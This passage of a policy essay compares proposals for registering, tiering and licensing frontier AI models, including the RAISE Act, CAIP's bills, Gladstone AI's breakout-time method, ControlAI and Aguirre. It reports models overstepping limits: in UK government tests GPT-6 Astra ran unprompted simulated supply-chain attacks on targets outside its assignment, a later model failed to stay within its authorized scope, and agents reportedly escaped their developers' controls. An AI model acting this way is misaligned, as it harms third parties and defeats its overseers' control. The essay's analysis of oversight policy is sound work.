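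Officials would also have trouble spotting a false entry. They could check some figures against each other with the formula C = 6ND. If Model B's developer reported 400 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the formula would give only 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and officials could question the mismatch. But a developer could pass this check by submitting false figures that were consistent with each other. It could claim 300 billion parameters and 45 trillion tokens, which gives 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and say that Model B did not need to be registered. The Federal Select Agent Program sends inspectors to verify what pathogen laboratories report. McKernon and colleagues left audits of AI companies to later rules.

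### Public or confidential entries

When Hadfield and colleagues published their proposal, a draft of the EU's AI Act would have required developers to register details of their foundation models in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues preferred that developers disclose this information only to the government, which would have to keep it confidential to protect trade secrets. They left room for sharing other information with the public. Hadfield had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018.

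McKernon and colleagues proposed keeping nearly all of the registry secret. The public could check whether a developer had registered a particular model, but only approved officials could read the rest. Besides protecting trade secrets, they were concerned that test results could show a criminal what a model can do or how to get around its safeguards, and that details of a competitor's progress could encourage companies to race. They also expected a private registry to be quicker to set up, partly because it would attract less public scrutiny and less resistance from AI companies.

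The policy's first proposers defended it on democratic grounds, so less scrutiny is an odd advantage to claim for it. A confidential registry would let officials see what companies are building, but voters and independent scientists would still depend on what the companies publish. Other registries share more with the public. The EU's chemicals registry, for example, publishes how a substance is classified and labeled but keeps its full composition and how companies make it confidential.

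American states have leaned toward publication, at least for safety policies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that all of them call for developers to publish a safety framework, though often with parts removed. Publication also matters to people who want to check the companies' work. On November 10, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a state center to evaluate AI systems independently, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026). Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* noted that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. Confidential registry entries would not help it unless the law gave its researchers access.

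Keeping the registry confidential also depends on how well the government can protect its information. McKernon and colleagues cited the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers based in China obtained 22.1 million records. They also cited a break-in by a nun and two pacifists, who spent several hours inside a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium. They proposed limiting access, following international information security standards and collecting less information. The registry would not collect the locations of data centers, for instance, because these could help someone plan an attack or sabotage.

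They were less strict about evaluations. On their sample form, developers would report successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and, where possible, the results of individual test questions. Anyone who stole these entries would have a guide to the weaknesses of every registered model. Officials need to know that a safeguard failed, but the registry could hold only a summary, and officials could read the full results at the company.

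### Registration and notification laws

When McKernon and colleagues wrote, some governments already had registries for other purposes. Since 2019, New York City has kept a list of algorithmic tools its agencies use. China announced a national registry in 2021 for algorithms that can influence public opinion, and later extended it to generative AI. China requires providers to file basic information and a self-assessment within 10 days of publication. The EU's AI Act requires registration of high-risk systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement, but this registry mainly holds contact details and covers systems based on their use, regardless of model size.

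Three other measures are closer to the proposals for frontier models:

| Measure | What developers must report | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training activities and plans, security, ownership of weights, safety test results | Quarterly, under a proposed rule | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | That a model meets the criterion for systemic risk | Within two weeks | Applies since August 2025 |
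| New York's RAISE Act | Company names, offices, owners and contacts | January 1, 2027, then at least every two years | Portal open, duty not yet in force |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required more information about development than either registry proposal. Companies had to report ongoing and planned training of models above its threshold, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. Under detailed rules that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024, companies would have reported each quarter what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would put constant pressure on companies and add little to what officials would learn from updates twice a year.

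President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His administration later wanted some of the same information. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered requiring a review of such models before release. According to CSIS, the order it issued in June created only a voluntary framework, under which companies can give the government access to models before deploying them. Five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also have testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. Officials can learn more about a model by testing it under these arrangements than they would from a registration form, but companies can decline to take part.

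Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the criterion for systemic risk or the developer learns that it will. Model B's developer planned a training run far above the EU threshold, so it would have to notify the Commission well before release and possibly before training began. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the criterion. The act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. The list is a compromise between the public database in the 2023 draft and the almost entirely confidential registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed.

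New York added its registry after the rest of its law. The bill that Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), did not require registration. Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. That version replaced the bill's cost-based thresholds with California's compute and revenue thresholds.

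Only large developers must register. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out the statute, which bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Its timing is stricter than the 2024 design's because it covers development and internal use as well as public release.

The statement is mostly about the company. A developer must give its names and addresses and three contacts for inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company needs to list only owners of 50% or more. The state will publish the names of the developers that have filed, and those developers will share the cost of running the program.

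The statute does not list a model's size, training data or capabilities among the required contents, although the state office that runs the registry can ask for more. Other parts of the law partly make up for this by requiring developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, and large developers to publish a safety framework as well. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that large developers will send the state a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments every three months. These summaries cover risks from internal use, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so New York will receive some information about models that the public can't use yet.

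Hochul said in September 2026 that registration would begin in November, and the state opened its portal that month. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have until January 1, 2027, to register. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the law sets a daily fine for a missing or false statement, but when the portal opened, a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the requirement against companies that don't register.

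## When authors thought licensing was justified

A registry can show officials that a company has built a dangerous model, but they need a separate power to stop its release. Early writers on licensing disagreed about when governments should have that power. Some wanted to wait until the danger was clear and regulators knew how to test for it. Others thought governments had to start preparing well before then.

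### From certification to licensing

Anderljung and colleagues described three ways to make developers follow safety standards. The mildest is voluntary certification, in which companies adopt a shared set of practices and an outside body checks whether they comply. Certification also trains assessors and produces standards that a government can later adopt. European product-safety law has relied on industry standards since the 1980s to settle what phrases like "sufficiently robust" mean in practice. Anderljung and colleagues expected that certification alone would not be enough for frontier models, and probably not for the best models of 2023 either.

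Under a mandate, the standards are binding, and a supervisory authority can investigate companies, publicize violations and impose fines. The authority acts only after a breach, but it can still act before anyone is hurt. If the rules require developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, the authority can fine a developer for skipping the test even if no one has misused the model.

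Licensing is the strictest of the three, and Anderljung and colleagues consider it justified only for "the highest-risk AI activities," where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other regulatory approaches appear inadequate. Elsewhere in the white paper they ask for evidence of a "sufficient chance" of such harm, which sounds like a higher bar, since almost any frontier model has some potential for large-scale harm. They don't say what chance would be sufficient or how large the harm must be.

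Licensing passes the test only if the danger is serious and milder approaches don't work. Suppose a model could help a novice make a pathogen, but the threat of fines had reliably led every developer to install good safeguards. Licensing would fail the test despite the serious danger, because a milder approach was working.

Anderljung and colleagues did not think licensing was justified for the systems of 2023, and warned that it could burden developers out of proportion to the risks. They thought it might become right to regulate frontier AI development like other high-risk industries if models began to pose risks above "a high threshold of severity."

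### What regulators would need first

A licensing office would need good tests, because the results would determine whether a company may sell its product. In 2023 most tests for dangerous capabilities were improvised. An evaluator chose a harmful behavior and tried various ways to get the model to produce it, so a different evaluator might have reached a different result. Anderljung and colleagues wanted tests that work the same way for every model, depend little on the evaluator's judgment and strongly indicate whether the model has the ability. They also wanted regulators with enough expertise to avoid depending on the companies they oversee.

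They worried that rules written too early would ossify, staying in force after the technology had changed. A badly aimed rule could even slow AI safety research and worsen the problem it was meant to solve. They proposed updating the requirements regularly with advice from technical experts.

They also worried about capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. To reduce this risk, they suggested involving many interest groups in rulemaking, consulting independent experts, rotating staff and making officials wait before taking jobs at companies they had regulated. They warned that even a well-staffed regulator might strengthen the biggest companies, and that a government could abuse its power over AI for narrow political ends.

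Governments have good reason to act before these preconditions are met. An agency learns a lot about regulating by doing it, and a dangerous model may arrive while a government is still waiting for perfect tests. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to start developing standards and collecting information right away, and to keep licensing for later.

### Registering first, or preparing to license

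Hadfield and colleagues made a similar case for delay, allowing that disclosure and auditing might prove enough without licensing. They gave a model used to manage the power grid as an example of something that might need a license. This ties the license to a particular use, whereas Anderljung and colleagues were concerned with what a model might do regardless of who used it.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues argued that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as autonomous ones that could evade human control. They said governments should also be able to halt development, limit what such systems may do in important social roles, and require security that could withstand hackers working for a foreign state. These restrictions would last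 until adequate protections were ready.

Bengio and colleagues did not call for licensing the models of 2024 either. They differed from the white paper mainly in how they treated uncertainty. They pointed out that tests can reveal a dangerous ability in a model but cannot reliably rule one out. Because a regulator who waits for evidence of danger could wait too long, they put the burden on developers to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

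Bengio and colleagues wanted strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and to relax if progress slows. Congress could then settle the rules before a crisis. People who expect slow progress could accept such a law because they would expect it to apply rarely. But officials would have to measure the milestones with imperfect tests, so Bengio and colleagues recommended large safety margins. This means setting the milestones well below the level of real danger, so the law would also restrict some models that turn out to be harmless.

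Hadfield co-wrote all three works, which mostly recommend different steps in the same plan. A government could register models now, hire experts and write standards, and require licenses once the danger justified them. The main disagreement is over how much evidence a government should need before requiring licenses.

### Doubts that licensing could work

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the registry proposal, also co-wrote a more skeptical article with ten other scholars, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). They asked whether developers could comply with the leading proposals and whether compliance would reduce the harm.

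Guha and colleagues used biological weapons as a test case for licensing. In 2023, researchers at MIT asked students without scientific training to see whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They compared the alarm to fears about amateur biologists in 2010, after scientists announced the first synthetic life form. The disasters predicted then did not follow. If a chatbot adds little to what a library offers, a license for chatbots won't prevent much bioterrorism. A government might do better to tighten laboratory regulation and control of the supply of raw materials.

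Anderljung and colleagues accept the principle behind this objection. They would call a capability dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. So the disagreement is mostly about how much models help, and that can change as they improve. The suggested controls on physical materials would also work much better against pathogens than against cyberattacks, which need only a computer.

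Guha and colleagues, like Salvador, doubt that a regulator could easily write good standards for a general-purpose model, even if the danger is real, because the developer may not know most of the model's eventual uses.

Model updates matter more under licensing than under registration, because a licensing office would have to decide which updates must wait for a new approval. The FDA has begun to let medical device makers get advance approval for limited updates, but not for changes such as use on a new patient population. The agency has had years to learn how to regulate AI devices, since it approved its first in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. But each of those devices has a much narrower purpose than a frontier model.

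The FDA's drug reviews also show how hard it would be for a licensing agency to keep up with AI developers. The median review time fell from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to about ten months in 2018, and researchers suspect that the agency saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence. Even ten months is a long wait for an AI company. According to an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, Anthropic's draft prospectus described "a continuous and overlapping cadence" of product launches as inherent to staying at the frontier.

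*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a shorter policy brief, proposes alternatives to licensing. Companies would report harmful incidents, private auditors would check companies' claims under government oversight, and existing agencies would get stronger powers. A light form of registration could help officials who find a flaw in one model identify others that share it. The 2024 article also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, as a trial before any licensing regime.

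The brief also warns that a licensing agency and its standards would take "months, if not years" to set up. That counts against relying on licensing to solve an immediate problem. But it is also a good reason to start early, as Bengio and colleagues recommended, if one expects to need licenses within a few years.

In the United States, licensing would also face constitutional limits. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, but that this would not rule out regulation. They add that lawmakers must consider how much authority an agency has and how courts would review its decisions.

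### How the conditions stood in 2026

The evidence from 2026 supports some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition for licensing | Who proposed it | Evidence from 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of possible large-scale harm | Anderljung and colleagues | Company and UK government findings on cyberattacks; weaker findings on chemical and biological weapons | Mostly for cyberattacks, partly for weapons |
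| Other approaches look inadequate | Anderljung and colleagues | Companies can drop voluntary promises; no federal mandate for frontier models | Only for voluntary promises |
| Systems that could get around human control | Bengio and colleagues | AI agents escaped their developers' controls | Early signs |
| Registration as a foundation | Hadfield and colleagues | New York opened a portal; no national registry | No |
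| Standards and tests that suit general-purpose models | Anderljung and colleagues; Guha and colleagues | Government testing has improved; the federal benchmark is classified | Partly |
| Safeguards against ossification, capture and abuse | Anderljung and colleagues | The federal framework is unpublished | Not visibly |

### Evidence that the danger has grown

The clearest change is in cyberattacks. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability in its own safety framework. Seven months earlier, it had launched its first model that it treated as High, the level below. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and gave the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

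A company's own rating is imperfect evidence, since the company might inflate it to attract customers or lower it to avoid regulation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided some independent support. It tested an early version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

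These attacks were simulated and ran without the public version's safeguards, so the figures don't measure how often Astra would attack real targets. But the attacks are relevant to both dangers that the early authors described, because a criminal could misuse the ability and the model used it without instructions. The same skills can also help defenders, as Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023, if companies find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Even so, the case for possible large-scale harm is far stronger than it was in 2023.

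The evidence on weapons is less clear. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors," but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic is right, Guha and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia no longer holds for models like this one. But well-resourced groups are much rarer than the non-experts Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, and controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers would still hinder such groups.

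Nobody has settled how severe a risk must be before the government steps in. Anthropic offered one answer in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress in October. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would let the government stop particular models, but it would not make every developer get permission first. It also requires an imminent risk, which is a much stricter test than the white paper's "potential" for harm and is better suited to an emergency power than to a routine license.

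### How well voluntary commitments worked

Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to commit to specific safety measures if tests revealed specific dangers. These promises would cover the period before laws were ready, and they did not expect them to replace regulation. Companies have sometimes shown restraint after making such promises. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

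But a company can also withdraw a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is when a pause would hurt the company most and the public would most need it to keep its promise.

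Anthropic also faces financial pressure not to pause. The Common Dreams article cites reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. A long pause would leave Anthropic paying for computers it couldn't fully use. The White House agreement that six AI and chip companies signed on September 29 would not change this, because it is voluntary and nonbinding.

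There is now good evidence that voluntary promises are inadequate, which supports binding mandates. But the white paper's test requires showing that mandates would fail too before a government turns to licensing, and this evidence doesn't show that. The federal government has not tried mandates, and Just Security reported that bills on frontier AI had repeatedly stalled in committee. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's has yet to take effect.

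The EU's AI Act offers a little evidence about binding rules. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The company also had not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks this may be partly because it is uncertain which incidents the law covers. A clearer definition would fix that uncertainty without a licensing regime.

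The writer in Common Dreams wants licensing without trying mandates first. He argues that insurance and lawsuits assume a company can pay for the harm it causes, and nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe, so the government has to act beforehand. He is right about lawsuits, but a supervisor can also act before any harm occurs, by fining a company for missing a safety test. Licensing has an advantage over such fines when they would be small next to the profit from releasing early, or when the first violation could be irreversible, as when a company publishes a dangerous model's parameters.

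### Whether regulators are ready

A government can have good reason to fear a model but be badly prepared to license it. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the June 2026 executive order behind the voluntary federal framework told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model qualified for the framework.

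Within weeks, the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime in practice. The government reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

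The technical basis for licensing is stronger than the legal basis. The British tests of Astra show that a government body can now measure some dangerous capabilities in detail, which was much harder to claim in 2023. But a developer can't prepare for a benchmark it isn't allowed to see, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply an unpublished framework fairly. CSIS found that as of June 2026, American states and foreign countries still disagreed on key definitions and on which developers to cover.

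TechDefused's *The White House just proved Anthropic's own argument* reports that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, argued in *The Guardian* that the June action against Anthropic supported the case for licensing. The earlier paper had asked governments only to be prepared to license future systems. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the intervention as licensing in its worst form, arbitrary and after the fact, but accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

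The Cato Institute (2026) argued against licensing altogether, warning that an agency with the power to approve AI models would probably punish companies the government disliked. Anderljung and colleagues had worried about the same abuse of power. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had banned from Pentagon contracts in February. But the government intervened in June without a licensing law. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would make retaliation harder to hide, though officials could still abuse it.

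Hadfield's view changed less, and her 2026 paper still defended a registry.

Some members of Congress want to move faster than any of these authors proposed in 2023. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would also need government authorization to develop other advanced models and approval to deploy them. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would make those decisions, so the bill would create the regulator and the licensing system at the same time.

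The head of that department could change the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology improved, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). This would help keep the definition from becoming outdated, but would also give one official a great deal of power over who needs permission. Wilkins reported in November that the bill was gaining support after Democrats won control of Congress, though it was unclear whether the party's moderates would back it.

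## Tiers of duties that rise with compute or capability

A government can combine registration and licensing by sorting models into tiers. It can ask for registration in a low tier, require a license in a higher one and forbid anything above that. Several groups have drafted regimes like this, but they disagree about where each tier should start and whether compute, test scores or a model's general traits should determine its tier.

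### Why one threshold may not be enough

A law with a single threshold imposes all its requirements at the same level of compute. If the threshold is 10^24 FLOP and the law requires a license, the developer of Model A, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, must wait for permission even though the model is probably harmless. If legislators raise the threshold to 10^26 to exempt that developer, officials get no information about models below it, including any that turn out to be dangerous. A law with two thresholds could require developers to report information above 10^24 FLOP and to get a license above 10^26.

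The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued in comments on a draft report about frontier models for California that policies against different harms should use different criteria to decide whom they cover, because they concern different models and companies. Legislators may worry more about slowing innovation when a rule affects many startups in a field like health care than when it affects a few large developers with stable investment.

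Tiers also give officials some warning. If a model turns out to be dangerous halfway through training, a regulator that has registered the project knows who is training it and where. But each boundary between tiers needs a definition, which companies can dispute or avoid meeting.

### The Center for AI Policy's four classes

The most detailed tiered design is a model bill, a draft that any legislator could adopt. The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit in Washington, announced it in April 2024 as the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (*Release*, 2024). The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. *RTFB* (2024), a section-by-section review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the bill's definitions of three of its four classes and describes the fourth.

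| Class | Which models | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low-concern | No capabilities likely to pose major security risks; initially, anything below 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Medium-concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; initially, 10^24 FLOP or more, unless a higher class applies | Register a training plan in advance and test every month |
| High-concern | At least one such capability, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
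| Extremely high-concern | The agency defines the class within 12 months | The agency sets deployment requirements within 30 months |

The bill defines its classes by capability and uses compute only to set a model's starting class. It gives bioweapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous agents as examples of major security risks. Model A starts as medium-concern because it uses more than 10^24 FLOP. Its developer must register a training plan that states who is training the model, the most compute they will spend, the model's purpose and where the training will happen, including any cloud service. The plan must also list the model's final benchmark scores. Mowshowitz found this odd, since nobody has those scores before training and a forecast would make more sense.

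The developer can then start training without approval, but it has to test the model every month. If the model scores 80% on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill, it becomes high-concern, and the developer must report the result and stop training. Suppose Model A's best score is 64% in March, 73% in April and 81% in May. The developer has to stop in May, even though it has used no more compute than it planned.

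A high-concern model needs four permits because the bill treats each stage of the model's life as a separate risk. Model B, with its 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, would need all four if it was close to the frontier when its developer trained it. The hardware permit would cover one particular collection of chips, and the developer would have to apply again before adding substantially to that collection. The training permit would cover one system with the features described in the application. The permit for weights, the model's trained parameters, would let the developer possess only that set. The deployment permit would cover the final version and a specific group of users.

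McKernon and colleagues' registry would require only a name for the September version of Model B, which had some extra training. Under the 2024 bill, the developer would need new permits for training, weights and deployment if officials considered the change substantial. If it later wanted to sell the model to a very different group of customers, it would need another deployment permit, bringing the total for the model and its update to eight.

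Mowshowitz supported the idea of separate permits but worried about how it would work in practice, because the agency would have to approve trivial changes quickly and still examine dangerous ones closely. He also couldn't tell what counted as a new feature. A broad reading might cover software built around a model, or even a new button in a chatbot's interface, while a change that made the model faster might not count at all, even though it would matter more for safety than the button.

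The bill leaves the extremely high-concern class mostly undefined. When writing rules for the class, the agency would consider whether a system's architecture is fundamentally safe and whether there is a mathematical proof that it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably acts as intended. It would also consider whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, copy itself without human help, or speed up science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz thought no system powerful enough to belong in this class could currently meet such conditions, so the class would in effect be a ban. He mainly objected that nobody could tell where the ban began, which means Congress would be voting for the strictest tier without knowing whether any company was close to it.

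### What the 2025 bill changed

A year later, the center published a much narrower bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and those that build narrow AI with limited applications (Center for AI Policy, 2025). At the 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $1 billion would buy about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to train Model B almost twelve times.

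The center's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes a system of permits based on independent private audits. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would need auditors to certify that its safeguards were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office would review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing the permit. The center's announcement mentions permits only for deployment. For data centers, it describes minimum standards for security and for checking customers' identities.

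The $1 billion exemption in the 2025 bill addresses the complaint that the 2024 bill would burden small companies, but it defeats much of the purpose of the medium-concern class. It completely exempts the small company in the earlier example, which distills a dangerous model the size of Model A. The 2024 bill would have required that company to register a plan and test every month, so officials would probably have learned of the danger.

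A federal bill from July 2026 also divides companies by size but still places some duties on the smaller ones. Representative Trahan's office says in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) that every frontier developer would publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. The bill's text, published by her office as *The Frontier Act* (2026), adds a class of very large developers. A government-licensed private auditor would assess their safety practices.

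### Gladstone AI's breakout times

The Center for AI Policy's first bill corresponds to one part of an action plan that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department, according to the center's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* page (2024). The plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), drew on conversations with more than 200 people in government, industry and AI safety groups, but it does not represent the department's views. It recommends interim safeguards and export controls for the first one to three years, followed by an agency with the power to license AI development and deployment.

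Harris and colleagues proposed calculating thresholds from the "breakout timeline," the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model that equals the current best. Regulators first decide how much warning the government needs, then work out how much compute people can have without oversight. In their example, the target is a breakout timeline of 18 months for an equivalent of GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

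A simplified calculation shows the reasoning. If training a model takes C operations and an actor's chips perform H operations per second, the breakout time is

T = C / H

Suppose the best model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, so the government would have to watch any collection of chips faster than about 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so this threshold equals a little over 400 H100s running at full speed. If officials feared that someone had a secret method that halved the compute needed, they would have to lower the threshold to 2.1 × 10^17 to keep the same 18 months.

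This method gives a reason for the number, which a round figure like 10^25 lacks. Regulators can also use it to decide what to do when algorithms improve. But the result depends on guesses about secret methods and hidden chips. Even with 18 months of warning, a government still needs to know whether the model at the end of that period is dangerous.

The plan's tiers drew attention mostly for their numbers. *Time* magazine reported that developers would need permission to train above one level of compute, and that training above a higher level would be illegal. The agency could, for example, set the higher level just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, then the most advanced models. Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* praised the plan's structure but called its thresholds too aggressive. Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, replied that the numerical thresholds were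 all only illustrations and that any specific number might soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but thought people would treat the examples as proposals anyway.

Both had a point, since a regulator should be able to change the numbers but a legislator can't tell how strict a regime is without them. The plan would have outlawed the next generation of models at its example threshold, while a threshold a hundred times higher would have left developers free to apply for licenses for years.

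### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, gives numbers in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The paper proposes what it calls a three-tiered licensing system, but the licenses apply to different activities and don't get progressively stricter.

A developer would need a training license for any model above 10^25 FLOP. It would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risks, including how it would shut down a system that became too dangerous. A data center or cloud provider with capacity above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute license and have to track its hardware and verify its customers' identities. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application license and have to declare the application's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic for applications that closely resemble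 existing ones and don't make the model significantly more capable.

The compute license has a very low threshold. About 100 H100 chips can perform 10^17 operations per second, and at full speed they would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is too long to be a reasonable way to train a licensed model. ControlAI's threshold makes more sense as a precaution against developers splitting one large training run among many small data centers. It would also cover many businesses that never train large models.

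Unlike the other designs, ControlAI's includes bans that apply to every model, however small. The regulator would prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that escapes its designated environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI. It would also prohibit systems whose developers can't make a good safety case about their dangerous capabilities. In the international version of the proposal, a developer that breaks a ban can lose its license.

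These bans could cover the small company with the distilled model, because ControlAI would prohibit AI systems from developing other AI systems. But that wording could also outlaw ordinary work, such as using a model to generate training data for a harmless translation program. The regulator would have to decide which cases mattered, and ControlAI doesn't say how.

Gladstone AI later made a similar proposal in a policy guide for Congress, calling for tiered licensing of model developers, hardware providers and data center companies. It also proposed that developers be required to show, before they begin building a model, high confidence that it will be safe, a requirement that testing a finished model cannot meet.

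### Aguirre's risk tiers and a Chinese negative list

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, ties duties to whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks with little human oversight, and generality is the ability to do many kinds of tasks. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

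A system that is strong in none of these traits would have no special duties. One that is strong in a single trait, like a program that only predicts protein structures, could need a safety case before deployment, depending on its use. A system strong in two would need registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits before release. For a system strong in all three, the national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began, and the developer would have to meet much stricter conditions for deployment. Aguirre would also prohibit any model that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, until countries agreed to lift the cap.

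He argues that AI becomes hard to control when these traits are combined. A narrow expert system can't do much outside its field, and a general chatbot that waits for instructions gives people a chance to intervene. His tiers are therefore better than compute at distinguishing a protein model from an autonomous hacking system that took the same compute to train. But the duties depend on whether a system has each trait, and each trait is a matter of degree. Developers can also add autonomy after release by connecting a model to tools and letting it run for longer, which could move it into a higher tier without further training.

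A model AI law that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published in 2023 proposes a simpler system with two tiers. A national AI authority would write and regularly update a "negative list" of AI products and services. Developers and providers would need a permit for those on the list and would only have to file information about the rest. China already uses negative lists in its investment rules, where businesses need special permission only for listed activities.

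This is effectively a two-tier regime, with registration below and licensing above. Whether a product is listed depends on its importance to the economy and society and how much harm could follow if someone attacked or misused it, so a model would not move up automatically when it passed a compute threshold. Companies could use the list easily once officials had written it. But a general-purpose model doesn't fit neatly into a list of products and services, since the same model can tutor a child or help someone break into a bank. The authority could list whole classes of models, but it would then need to define them, most obviously by compute or capability.

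### Models A and B under each regime

The table assumes that Model A shows no dangerous abilities and is strong only in generality. It assumes that Model B is near the frontier and is strong in generality and intelligence but not autonomy. For Gladstone AI's plan, the table uses the example threshold just above GPT-4 and Gemini.

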